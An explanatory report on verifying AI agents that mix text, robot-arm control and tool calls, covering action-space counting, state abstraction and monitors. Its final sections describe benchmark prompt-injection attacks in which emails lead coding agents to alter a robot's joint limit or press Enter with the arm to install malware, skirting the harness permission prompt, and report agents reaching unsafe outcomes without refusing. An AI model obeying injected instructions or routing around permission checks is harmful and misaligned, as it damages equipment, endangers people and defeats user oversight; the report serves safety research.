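# Action-space size and the verification of AI agents that combine text, robot control and tool calls

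## Agents that write text, move hardware and call software tools

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting on its surroundings, observing the result and acting again. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. Ordinary software called the harness passes instructions to the model, carries out its requests and keeps a record. Within a single run, some agents now write text for people or other programs, move hardware such as a robot arm, and call external software such as a mail program or a database.

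Verifying such an agent means trying to establish that it stays within stated limits. Engineers can sometimes test every sequence of actions for a very simple machine, but these agents allow far too many. Engineers instead test a sample, prove statements about a simplified description, monitor the agent while it runs, or remove some of the actions it can take. So far, agents' ways of acting have grown faster than engineers' ways of checking them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed work up to August 2026 and found good evidence that agents' interfaces had widened. It found weaker evidence that anyone could confirm success, rule-following and side effects without relying on the model's own account. These findings are based on representative cases and are not presented as a measured trend.

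### Basic terms

At each step an agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or the contents of a file, and takes an *action*. The *action space* is the set of all actions it can take at one step. The *policy*, usually written π, is the rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has observed. In a language-model agent the policy is a probability distribution over possible actions, so the same observations can lead to different actions.

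*RoboSafe* (2025), a paper on guarding robots at run time, writes the policy as aₜ = π(oₜ, T), where the action at step t depends on the current observation and the instruction T. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses aₜ = π(I, o₀…oₜ, c₀…cₜ), where I is the instruction, o₀…oₜ are all the camera images so far, and c₀…cₜ are all the text that software has returned so far, including emails, web pages and values from the robot's driver. This second version is closer to how language-model agents work. An email that the agent opened at step 3 stays in the model's input and can still alter a movement at step 40, so a checker that receives only the latest image and the proposed action has less information than the policy.

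A *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run. Sun and Zhang define it over *states* instead, meaning the actual condition of the world at each step. Observations and states can differ. For example, a camera may show a clear liquid in a vial, while the state includes which liquid it is.

An agent acts through three kinds of output, or *channels*: text, motor commands and tool calls. A *tool call* is a structured request from the model to external software, with a name and arguments. One channel can trigger another, as when a call named `navigate` starts thousands of motor commands. Developers also have some choice over which channel an action uses. Google's programming guide *Robotics with streaming* shows how to declare speech as a tool, so that the model requests a spoken sentence in the same format as an arm movement.

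### One cycle, from camera image to result

The same guide describes the full cycle of a run with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google model that plans robot tasks. Before the run, the developer lists the robot's available actions as functions, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. For example, `navigate` takes the name of a place. During the run, the model takes in text, sound and camera images, and when it selects an action, it outputs a tool call rather than moving the robot directly. A loop in the developer's program receives the call, runs the matching function in the robot's software and returns the result to the model, which then selects its next call. For physical actions, the developer must switch on a "blocking" setting, which makes the model wait until the robot has finished.

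The model does not respond to camera images alone, so Google suggests that the program send a heartbeat message once a second. Each message contains the latest image and a short text prompting the model to assess whether the current step is going well, whether it is complete, and whether the robot has reached the overall goal.

The model receives whatever the developer's function returns. In Google's sample code, that function is a placeholder that reports success for every call. If a developer left a similar placeholder in place on a real robot, the model would receive "success" even after the robot dropped a vial. The camera provides a second, imperfect source of evidence. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model assigned video frames to five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy, while random guessing would give about 20%. On a separate test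 of finding when a key event happens, its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average.

### Three architectures and what a checker can read

One design uses a single network for text, robot control and other tasks. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used the same set of weights to chat, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It represented every input and output, including joint movements, as tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, applied the idea to a model already trained on images and text from the web. RT-2 represents each dimension of the arm's movement as small steps, each with its own token, so the network outputs movements the same way it outputs words. It is an early example of a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to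 robot motion. Google DeepMind described its first Gemini Robotics model as a language model with physical actions added as a new type of output. The technical report does not explain how those actions are encoded, according to dansuh17's personal reading notes, *gemini robotics* (2025).

When a single network controls the robot, a checker has the images, the instruction and a stream of numbers. It can compare each number with the joint's limits, but it has no procedure to read because, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out in a survey of agents that program robots, the network's behaviour lies in its learned weights. Some VLAs also write text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists text and action as outputs, whereas its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, the page for a model that runs on the robot, lists only action. Text beside the motion can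 help a human reader, but it does not by itself guarantee that the motion follows the text.

In the planner design, one model does the reasoning and passes movement to a second model that controls the robot. Google DeepMind's current release is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable VLA. It controls machines from tabletop arms to humanoids, including hands with 22 degrees of freedom, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reported a trial at two Mercedes-Benz plants in which a reasoning model followed the workflow while the action model drove arms and hands; the company's wider set of test tasks included handling liquids with a pipette. ER 2, the planner Google has offered to developers since July, divides the work in the same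 way. Hansen and Xu explain that developers can declare a VLA or a navigation interface as a tool, alongside web search or their own functions. ER 2 outputs only text, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, so every movement it starts has to pass through a readable request.

The main gain for a checker is the typed call, which names an operation and its arguments. Zhu and Cai consider this the most legible interface an agent can have, since the receiving software can authenticate the caller, validate the arguments and record the request before it acts. However, a call to the VLA such as "put the vial in the rack" doesn't specify which path the arm takes or how hard the gripper closes. A planner that can only choose from fixed motion skills leaves less open, because an engineer can examine each skill beforehand. In both cases the checker learns the plan one call at a time. Li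 and colleagues observe that the transcript of such a run records choices already made and doesn't specify any in advance.

A coding agent, which is a language model with access to a shell and a file system, does specify something in advance. It writes programs, runs them, reads the errors and revises the code. In Code as Policies, an early robot system of this type, the model wrote Python code that queried the camera software, calculated positions and called movement functions. Li and colleagues date the arrival of general-purpose coding agents in robot environments to 2026. These agents include Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for software work. Sun and Zhang describe coding agents that control a real robot arm without training on that arm or task.

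When an agent controls a robot by writing a program, a checker can read the whole program before anything moves, rerun it from a different starting position and compare it with an earlier version. If a grasp fails, the checker can find the faulty routine by line number. But a program that branches on what the camera shows may take a path that no reader considered, and the gripper can slip even when the code is correct. A coding agent also has much more freedom than a planner that selects from a list of functions, because it can combine those functions in its own loops and calculations and use the shell to reach software unrelated to the robot.

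### How fast each channel runs

These agents issue motor commands more often than text or tool calls. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, runs the action policy of its Helix model 200 times a second and the balance layer of Helix 02 a thousand times a second. Google has not disclosed the corresponding rates for Gemini Robotics 2.

Agents make tool calls slowly. ER 2's streaming interface accepts at most one camera image a second, and a blocking call lasts as long as the movement it starts, which suggests one physical call every few seconds. A coding agent may act on the robot less often because each of its actions is a whole program, which takes seconds to minutes to run, according to Li and colleagues. The agent's calls to files and email can follow one another more quickly, and a reasonable estimate is a few seconds per call. Text has no comparable rate, because a message takes effect when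 a person reads it or a program processes it, which may be the next day.

A policy that issues 200 motor commands a second issues 120,000 in a ten-minute run, while an agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 120. A check on every motor command has to finish within five milliseconds, which is long enough to compare numbers with limits but too short for a large language model to assess the scene. A check on each tool call can take a second or more without slowing the work much. Network delays complicate the timing when the action model runs on remote servers, as Gemini Robotics 2.5 does according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

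### A laboratory arm with an email account

Sun and Zhang assembled a coding agent, a robot arm and ordinary office software in order to measure what harm such an agent can do. A laboratory version of their set-up makes the terms concrete. One arm stands on a bench beside a rack of vials, a hotplate and a waste container. The coding agent that drives it has access to:

- a camera above the bench, and a function that returns the arm's position;
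- motion skills, which are functions such as `move_to`, `pick`, `place` and `pour`;
- a shell, in which it runs its programs;
- a file system with protocols, results and a robot configuration file, `robot_config.yaml`;
- an email account, from which it can read and send.

A chemist types, "Prepare the samples that Dana asked for this morning and send her the results." The agent searches the mailbox, opens Dana's message and reads the protocol file. It takes a picture of the bench, writes a program that picks up three vials and pours from each, and runs it. The motion skills turn the program's function calls into motor commands. The program prints its measurements, and the agent saves them in a file and uses a tool call to send an email whose body the model wrote. The agent has now acted through all three channels, and the content of an email from outside has helped determine where the arm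 went.

The configuration file connects the channels in a less visible way. It holds the joint limits, speed caps and gripper range that the robot's software applies. In Sun and Zhang's example, one joint has a limit of 320 degrees. They write the arm's physical behaviour as a function of the configuration θ, sₜ₊₁ = 𝒯_θ(sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state of the world and 𝒯 is the way it changes. Editing the file does not immediately move anything, but the same program can produce a different motion afterwards, in this run and every later one, until someone restores the old value.

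### Specifications and the main ways of checking

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the agent must or must not do, which a program can check. "At the end of the run, `robot_config.yaml` is identical to the copy made at the start" is a specification, but "Be careful with the vials" is too vague to be one. Software projects often come with tests that encode the expected behaviour. Instructions for physical tasks tend to leave it unstated. Li and colleagues give the example of how far a drawer must open before it counts as open. They also cite an analysis of failed robot runs by the developers of a system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of the failures, the success condition was missing from the instruction or contradicted it, so some recorded failures were partly due to the specification.

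A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up within a finite number of steps. Sun and Zhang's definition of an unsafe run has this form. They count a trajectory as unsafe if its state at any step falls in a fixed set 𝒰 of unsafe outcomes, such as injury, damage or a compromised computer. "The arm never pours into a vial whose label it has not read" is a safety property, since the first wrong pour proves the violation. "Dana eventually receives her results" is not, because the email may still arrive however long she has waited. Requiring the email to arrive within an hour would make it a safety property.

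*Testing* means running the agent on selected tasks and having a program, model or person judge whether each outcome was correct or safe. This examines the real agent, or a close copy in simulation, with all its faults. But a successful run shows only that the agent succeeded once, under those conditions. Physical tests are also harder to repeat than software tests because someone has to put the vials back, the liquid may be gone, and friction and sensor noise vary between trials.

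*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a specification. An engineer writes a description of the system, for instance the states that the bench can be in and the effect of each skill. A program then either searches all states that the description allows or constructs a logical proof that covers them. The result holds for every sequence within the description, including those that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't cover events that the description omits. If the description assumes that `pick` always succeeds, the proof remains valid even though the real robot sometimes drops a vial.

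In *runtime monitoring*, a program called a *monitor* reads the agent's action sequence as it unfolds and reports or blocks violations, without trying to predict behaviour in advance. The monitor in *RoboSafe* needs no access to the agent's internals. It receives the instruction, the current observation and the proposed action, keeps a short record of recent steps, and can block the action or insert a corrective one. A monitor must detect danger from the information it receives, and early enough to prevent harm. For example, it can block an email before the mail server accepts it, but it can only report a spill after the liquid has left the vial.

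## How many action sequences there are, and which counts matter

How many cases a test, proof or monitor must cover depends on whether the engineer counts whole sequences of actions or single actions in each situation. Over 30 steps, the laboratory arm and its office software allow about 10⁹⁹ sequences. If the engineer instead describes the bench by twelve yes-or-no facts and checks each action in each resulting situation, there are about eight million cases.

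### Rules for counting

When an agent picks one action per step from several lists, its number of options is the sum of the lists' lengths. An agent that can make any of 1,000 tool calls or any of 1,000 motions has 2,000 options at each step. If it must output a call and a motion together, the lengths multiply to give a million combinations, because any call can accompany any motion.

Successive steps multiply as well. If the action space contains |A| actions and a run lasts T steps, the number of sequences is

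|A| × |A| × … × |A| = |A|ᵀ.

Shorter runs hardly affect the total. With 2,000 actions, including every run of fewer than 30 steps adds about 0.05%.

This formula gives the *raw count*, the number of sequences that the interface permits, regardless of their likelihood or effect. The raw count includes sequences that make no physical sense. For example, the interface accepts a request to put down a vial that the gripper is not holding, then reports a failure.

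### The size of each channel

Text has the largest raw count of possible sequences for its length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ messages would remain.

A motor command usually sets several numbers at once. For an arm, these might be three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. If each of the seven has 256 levels, there are 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, possible commands. A fast policy issues 120,000 commands in ten minutes, so the raw count of possible sequences over that time has about two million digits.

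For tool calls, the simplest measure is the number of tools. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has 552 working tools from 65 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to software. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 1,665 tools built for a simulated retail business. Agents often see only some of the available tools. The tool descriptions in MCPVerse take up more than 147,000 tokens, and some of the model interfaces tested accepted no more than 128 or 512 tools. In PlanBench-XL, the agent searches for tools during the task and sees only the results. Searching narrows the choice at each step, but the agent can still reach most of the collection over a whole run. A PlanBench-XL task takes about 25 turns. If the agent could call any tool at each turn, and called one every turn, there would be about 3 × 10⁸⁰ possible sequences,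 counting only tool names.

*The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as either a tool together with a valid set of arguments or a final answer that ends the run. The number of possible tool calls is therefore the total number of valid argument sets across all tools. If an argument accepts free text, each possible text makes a different call, so a single `send_email` tool with a 100-token body has 10⁵⁰⁰ versions. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. The laboratory agent's shell is one tool, but it can do far more than a large collection of tools that only look up prices and stock levels.

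More tools can also give an agent ways to complete a task that the developers did not plan. Lei and colleagues found that a Qwen model's success rate rose from 44.8% with the minimum tools for each task to 53.2% with more than 220 tools, then fell to 31.6% with the full set. They attribute the rise partly to alternative solutions that the smaller sets had ruled out. Because a task can have many valid solutions, they score the final outcome rather than comparing the agent's calls with a prescribed list.

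### Order alone

Suppose the agent has to make 20 arm motions and 10 tool calls, each list in a fixed order, and can choose only how to interleave the two lists. The combined sequence has 30 positions, and choosing which 10 hold the tool calls determines the rest, so there are 30! / (20! × 10!) = 30,045,015 possible orders.

Many of these orders have the same effect. For example, it may not matter whether the agent reads a protocol file just before or just after the arm lifts a vial. But editing `robot_config.yaml` before a motion rather than after it can change the outcome a lot, because the file sets the speed caps for that motion.

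A program can check all 30 million orders against a rule such as "motion 7 must not start after the configuration edit" without going through them one by one. At any moment, the run has completed between 0 and 20 motions and between 0 and 10 calls, which gives 21 × 11 = 231 possible situations. Each can continue only with the next motion or the next call, so there are 430 possible steps in total. Checking these steps is enough because the rule concerns one motion and the calls already made when it starts.

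### Sequences and states on the laboratory bench

The same method works for the full example, where the agent is free to choose its actions as well as their order. Suppose its office software allows 1,000 distinct calls:

- reading or writing any of 350 files (700 calls);
- sending one of 10 attachments to one of 20 addresses (200);
- running one of 100 approved shell commands (100).

The arm allows 1,000 distinct motions. With ten vials and ten possible volumes, `pour` has 10 × 9 × 10 = 900 versions, because the source and the target must differ. The `move_to` skill adds 50 named positions, and `pick` and `place` add 25 motions each. This way of counting already simplifies the real interface, because it treats two emails with the same recipient and attachment as one action, whatever their wording.

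Over 30 steps, the agent can produce 2,000³⁰, or about 10⁹⁹, sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10⁹⁰ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

A *state abstraction* is a description of the world by a few relevant facts, which treats all situations that share those facts as one. For the bench, an engineer might choose these twelve:

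- the gripper is holding a vial;
- the agent has read that vial's label;
- the vial is open;
- the hotplate is switched on;
- something is standing on the hotplate;
- the waste container is full;
- a person is within reach of the arm;
- `robot_config.yaml` matches its starting copy;
- the agent has read an email from outside the laboratory;
- the agent has read the protocol;
- the results file exists;
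- the agent has sent the results.

Each fact is either true or false, so there are at most 2¹² = 4,096 states. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, distinguish the quantities that come up in such a description and warn against confusing them. For the bench, they are:

| What is counted | How | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | chosen by the engineer | 12 |
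| Actions at one step | 1,000 + 1,000 | 2,000 |
| States | 2¹² | 4,096 |
| Pairs of a state and an action | 4,096 × 2,000 | 8,192,000 |
| Sequences of 30 actions | 2,000³⁰ | about 10⁹⁹ |

For many safety properties, it is enough to check every pair of a state and an action. If a rule forbids certain actions in certain states, such as pouring before the agent has read the label, any sequence that breaks the rule does so at a particular step, where the agent takes one of the 2,000 actions in one of the 4,096 states. A program checking a thousand pairs a second would get through all 8,192,000 in under two and a half hours, and the result would cover runs of any length. The result also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, since the program considers every action in every state. Model checking, an automated search through the states in a system's description, limits the check to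 states that a run can reach.

Other work on agents uses the same idea. Liu and colleagues describe each PlanBench-XL tool by the types of data it needs and returns, such as a person's name or a purchase status. A program can then use a graph of states to find the call sequences that lead from the data in a question to the data in its answer. *GraphACM* (2026), a method for measuring how consistently an agent behaves, merges equivalent states from repeated runs into shared points on a graph. The graph then shows where two runs that reach the same state by different routes differ in their next actions.

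Every new fact doubles the number of states, so that number stays small only while there are few facts. Jiang and colleagues show that the number of facts grows with the number of objects. If the engineer records the positions of ten vials in ten slots, using one fact for each pairing of vial and slot, there are 100 facts and 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ combinations. Most of these are impossible, since a vial cannot stand in two slots. If each vial has its own slot, only 10! = 3,628,800 arrangements remain. A good description can exclude the impossible combinations, but the engineer has to build these limits into it.

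### When the description leaves out a fact

The eight million checks depend on two assumptions. The twelve facts must be enough to decide whether an action breaks a rule and, together with the action, to determine which facts may hold next. An action can still have more than one possible result. For example, a description can allow `pick` to end with or without a vial in the gripper, and the program then follows both results.

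The list above records whether the hotplate is switched on but not whether it is hot. Suppose the agent switches it off and ten seconds later places a vial of flammable solvent on it. The abstract description does not distinguish this plate from one that has been off all night. If the engineer permits the placement whenever the plate is off, the program approves it and the solvent may boil. If the engineer forbids the placement even when the plate is off, the program also rejects harmless placements on a cold plate.

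Adding "the hotplate is hot" as a thirteenth fact raises the number of pairs to about 16.4 million, which takes only a few more hours to check. Noticing that the fact is missing is harder, because the program still covers every state in the description and reports no gap.

One established technique adds detail automatically. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, propose adapting it to agents' plans. The program starts with a coarse description and searches it for violations. If a more detailed model rules out a violation, the program adds the detail needed to exclude it. This removes false alarms without requiring full detail everywhere. But if the detailed model also lacks the plate's temperature, the technique cannot supply it.

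### Tokens and parsed calls

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking agents' behaviour and conclude that exhaustive model checking is infeasible for long, open-ended runs. One reason they give is that the branching factor, the number of ways a run can continue at each step, equals the size of the model's vocabulary, about 100,000 tokens.

That figure mixes two kinds of step. The survey defines a plan as a sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools, so one step is a complete call made up of many tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 40-token call is one of 10²⁰⁰ possible strings. But the harness parses the model's output and rejects strings that do not form a valid call, so a checker at the tool interface receives only parsed calls. In the laboratory example, it has to distinguish 2,000 actions, including the motions, which is one-fiftieth of the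 vocabulary size.

The survey also states that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan, which is true if each different history counts as a separate state. If a fixed set of facts defines the state, the bench has at most 4,096 states, however long the run lasts. The survey's background material describes states by facts of this kind, such as whether the agent has authenticated or exceeded a budget. Also consistent with this, the survey reports that for one kind of runtime monitor, the computation needed to check an action does not depend on the plan's length.

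The conclusion may still hold for many agents, but for different reasons. If the shell accepts any command, the parsed call contains the word `shell` and a string, and the checker has to work out what the string would do. There are also too many states if an engineer cannot reduce the relevant facts to a manageable number. Finally, some checkers have to work with tokens. Agent-C, which the survey covers, applies its rules while the model is generating a call, so that the call complies with them.

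### How many sequences the agent is likely to produce

The raw count gives a sensible action and an absurd one the same weight. The *effective size* is the number of sequences the agent is at all likely to produce, measured from the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. If the agent takes action i with probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the effective number of options is exp(H). When all 2,000 actions are equally likely, exp(H) is 2,000. When one action is certain, it is 1.

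In an intermediate case, the laboratory agent takes one favoured action with probability 0.99 at every step and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other 1,999 actions. The entropy is about 0.132 per step, so each step has an effective 1.14 options. If the steps are independent, their entropies add up to about 3.96 over 30 steps, which gives an effective size of exp(3.96), or about 52 sequences out of 10⁹⁹.

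Language models concentrate their choices in this way. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, calculated the effective number of next tokens for Llama models. Training the models to follow instructions reduced that number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the first positions of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. These figures are for text and do not cover tool calls or robot motion.

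Repeated runs give a rougher measure for agents. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 short office tasks with ten simulated tools and ran each task ten times. Depending on the model, the ten runs contained on average between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct sequences of tool names, whereas 1,000 sequences are possible with just three calls to ten tools. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) found between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs when four models answered questions that required searching. Ten runs mainly reveal common behaviour, because they have a 90% chance of missing a sequence that occurs once in a hundred runs.

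The result also depends on what counts as the same sequence. In Yagubyan's tests, the arguments varied more than the tool names, and the final messages matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. These argument differences did not predict failure, and many were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a case-insensitive search. This may not hold for a robot arm, where two `pour` calls with different volumes can have very different effects.

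### Why unlikely sequences still matter

In the example above, the effective size is 52, but testing the 52 most likely sequences would cover only about 74% of the agent's runs. The agent takes the favoured action at all 30 steps in 74% of runs, and the other 51 sequences are so rare that they add almost nothing. The remaining 26% of runs are spread over an enormous number of sequences.

Suppose one of the 1,999 unlikely actions sends confidential results to the wrong address. The agent has about a five in a million chance of taking it at each step, or 0.015% per run. A laboratory that runs the agent a hundred times would probably never see it. Over 10,000 runs in many laboratories, the expected number of such emails is 1.5, and the chance of at least one is about 78%.

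An attacker can make an unlikely action much more likely. Effective size is specific to an input, and an email containing hidden instructions changes that input. An action with a probability of five in a million on ordinary mail may become the most likely one after the agent has read the attacker's message. In text experiments by Yang and colleagues, inserting unexpected text partway through an answer increased the effective number of next tokens again, which offers limited support for this. Most of their measurements leave out the least likely tokens, because the sampling method kept only the most likely ones at each position, up to 90% of the total probability. That is reasonable for studying ordinary output, but a safety estimate needs to include the omitted tokens.

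Effective size helps predict how much an agent's behavior will vary in normal use. Verifying a rule that must hold under attack requires counting all states and actions, including even the most improbable actions.

### When one action is a program

A coding agent can carry out many motions with one action. Suppose it writes a loop that picks up each of 96 vials, pours from it and puts it back. The harness records one action, running the program, while the arm makes 288 motions. Counting the whole program as one action reduces T from 288 to 1 but makes |A| enormous, since there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 300 tokens.

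The length of a program is a poor guide to how much it does, because a short program can describe a very large problem. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence description of 10,000 blocks, which expands into tens of thousands of lines in a formal planning language. In their experiments, the models wrote short Python programs that generated those lines.

A single program can also follow different paths. One that makes 20 yes-or-no checks of the camera image and acts on each result may have 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. A loop that repeats until a liquid looks clear has no maximum length unless the programmer sets one. However, counting program texts overstates the variety of behavior, because renaming a variable produces a new program with identical motions.

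Counting the functions that the program calls is more useful. If every movement passes through `move_to`, `pick`, `place` or `pour`, the checker has to handle the same 1,000 motions and 4,096 states however the program is written. This only works if the program has no other way to control the arm. A script that sends commands to the robot's driver through the shell bypasses these functions, so closing such routes is a large part of shrinking the action set.

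### Continuous motion

The count of 1,000 motions also assumed ten possible volumes and a list of named positions, but a program can calculate a volume of 3.72 millilitres or a position between two named ones. Joint angles can vary continuously, so the number of possible actions is infinite, and so is |A|ᵀ.

The earlier figure of 7 × 10¹⁶ commands reflects the choice of 256 levels per dimension, not a property of the arm. With 512 levels, the same arm has 128 times as many commands. Digital controllers store each value in a limited number of bits, and seven 32-bit values allow about 3 × 10⁶⁷ commands. But the arm moves continuously between commands, as does the liquid in a vial.

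Engineers can instead divide the range of motion into small regions and try to show that all motions within a region are safe. For seven joints that each turn through 320 degrees, there are 320⁷, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, regions one degree wide. Making the regions a tenth of a degree wide multiplies that number by ten million.

Testing one point in each region is informative only if a small change in the command causes a small change in the result. This usually holds while the arm moves through empty space, but it can fail on contact. For example, a gripper that comes down a millimetre too far left may knock the vial over instead of closing around it.

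A single fact can also cover a whole region. "The gripper is more than 20 centimetres above the bench" is true of infinitely many positions, and a checker can use it in a state abstraction like any other yes-or-no fact. The robot's software then has to keep the gripper above that height between commands as well as when the checker reads its position.

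## Harm that arises from combining permitted actions

The eight million checks on the laboratory bench covered motions and office software together, using one list of twelve facts. Checking each channel separately would be simpler but can miss harm, because an action in one channel can change the conditions that a check in another depends on. The robot's controller could compare movements with joint limits, a mail filter could check recipients, and the shell could accept only approved commands, yet all of these checks could pass in a run that does harm as a whole.

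### What the channels share

The agent's channels all act on the same laboratory. They can change the same files, settings and objects, and they can influence the same people. With three channels, there are six directions in which an action in one can alter the effect of an action in another. The laboratory agent could produce all six:

| First action | Action it alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Motor command | The agent raises a speed cap in `robot_config.yaml`, and the next pour is faster. |
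| Motor command | Tool call | The arm swaps two vials, and a script then records each measurement under the wrong name. |
| Text | Motor command | A message tells the chemist that the arm has finished, and she reaches into its path. |
| Motor command | Text | The arm knocks over a vial after photographing it, and the agent reports that the sample is ready. |
| Tool call | Text | The agent overwrites the results file, and its next summary gives the wrong figures. |
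| Text | Tool call | A message describes a command as routine, and a supervisor approves it. |

When the agent raises the speed cap, the file-system check passes because the agent has permission to edit the file and the new value is a valid number. The check on the pour also passes because the arm stays within its joint limits. But the liquid spills because the arm moves faster than the engineer assumed when approving `pour`.

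The message to the chemist is harder to guard against. The arm may have made the same movement safely a hundred times over an empty bench. Her hand is in the way only because of the message, which a program that reads motor commands can't access.

### When separate checks are enough

For each channel i, let Wᵢ be the set of facts that its actions can change. Let Rⱼ be the set of facts that decide whether an action in channel j is harmful, including facts that the checker never reads and simply assumes. Separate checks are enough if

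Wᵢ ∩ Rⱼ = ∅ for every two different channels i and j.

In words, no channel can write anything that the safety of another channel depends on.

To see why, suppose the condition holds and take any motion in a run that mixes motions, messages and tool calls. Only earlier motions or outside events can have changed the facts that decide whether this motion is harmful, and the check on motions has to allow for outside events anyway. Deleting every message and tool call from the run would therefore leave those facts the same. So if the motion is harmful in the mixed run, it is also harmful in a run of motions alone, which the check on motions already covers.

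An email can still lead the model to pick up a different vial, but the argument holds because the check allows only harmless motions, whatever the model's reason for choosing them.

Separation also greatly reduces the number of checks. Seven of the twelve facts about the laboratory describe the bench, and five describe files and email. If the two groups were independent, a program would need 1,000 × 2⁷ checks for the motions and 1,000 × 2⁵ for the office calls. The total is 160,000, about a fiftieth of the 8,192,000 needed when every action may depend on every fact.

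In the laboratory, the two groups are not independent, because the safety of a motion depends on whether `robot_config.yaml` still matches its starting copy. If the engineer adds that one fact to the check on motions, the motions need 1,000 × 2⁸ checks and the total is 288,000, still under 4% of the full number. The program checks motions with the file both unchanged and changed, so its result holds whatever the office software does. During a run, the checker has to read the file just before each motion, and the file must stay the same until the motion ends.

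The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. If the arm's controller has a built-in maximum speed that software cannot change, and every motion is safe at that speed, the agent can write any speed cap without making a motion unsafe. Otherwise, the engineer can remove the agent's write access to the file.

How often the condition holds depends on what counts as harm. *Action-level safety* means that each action obeys the rules, and engineers can often separate the channels for such rules. For example, an arm in a closed cell, with fixed limits and no keyboard in reach, can obey a rule against collisions whatever the agent writes in an email. *Task-level safety* means that the agent completes the whole task correctly and without a violation. Whether the arm has poured the right sample depends on the protocol file and on Dana's message, so engineers cannot verify this by checking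 the arm's motions alone.

### Two crossings between software and hardware

Sun and Zhang built ArmedAgent, a benchmark for coding agents that control a robot arm. It includes attacks that cross from software to hardware and from hardware to software. Both kinds begin with an indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider places instructions in content that the agent will read while carrying out a user's harmless request.

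In the first attack, an email falsely states that one joint of the arm can turn no more than 40 degrees. The agent then changes the limit in the configuration file from the correct 320 degrees to 40. A check on a single channel has no obvious grounds for blocking this, because reading email is part of the task, the agent is allowed to edit the file, 40 degrees is within the arm's real range, and all later movements stay within the new limit. But the joint loses seven-eighths of its range until someone restores the file, even in runs by people who never received the email.

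This edit makes the arm less useful but no more dangerous. Raising a speed cap by the same route could injure someone. Sun and Zhang count a configuration attack as successful once the file contains the attacker's value, whether or not the arm then moves.

The second attack uses the robot arm to compromise the computer. The screen shows a dialog that will install malicious software if someone confirms it, and the agent receives an email asking it to press Enter with the arm. If the agent tried to install the program through the shell, its harness would normally prompt the user for permission. The keystroke avoids that step because the computer receives it as ordinary keyboard input. A check on the arm's speed, force and position would find a small, gentle movement. To recognise the danger, a checker would need to know what was on the screen when the gripper reached the key.

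### What ArmedAgent measured

ArmedAgent has 36 tasks in five scenarios: home appliances, an office, a laboratory, changes to the robot's configuration, and drawing. Apart from the injection tasks, there are some in which the user deliberately asks for something harmful, such as a prohibited image. In others, the user makes an innocent request without noticing that the scene makes it dangerous. For example, the user asks the agent to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk.

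Sun and Zhang define this last situation precisely. They write h = 1 if the available information is enough to conclude that carrying out an instruction is unsafe, and h = 0 if it is not. With instruction I, general knowledge K and observation O, a risk depends on the scene when

h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1.

A checker that reads only the instruction cannot recognise such a risk, however much it knows about soldering irons.

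They tested three OpenAI models in the Codex coding agent, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. Every model had the same robot interface, instructions and limit on the number of steps. Human annotators watched the video of each episode and decided whether the agent had reached an unsafe outcome, refused, or tried and failed. The published percentages fit one episode per task, with one malicious-use episode missing for three of the five settings. The corresponding numbers of unsafe outcomes are:

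| Model | Innocent request | Malicious request | Injected instruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 72.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17 of 17 | 6 of 7 | 9 of 11 | 91.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14 of 17 | 5 of 7 | 9 of 11 | 80.0% |

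None of the agents refused a task or asked the user for confirmation. Whenever an episode ended safely, the agent had attempted the task and failed. Astra's lower rate at low effort therefore reflects less success at the tasks rather than greater caution. Sun and Zhang conclude that greater capability can increase the danger when awareness of safety does not improve with it.

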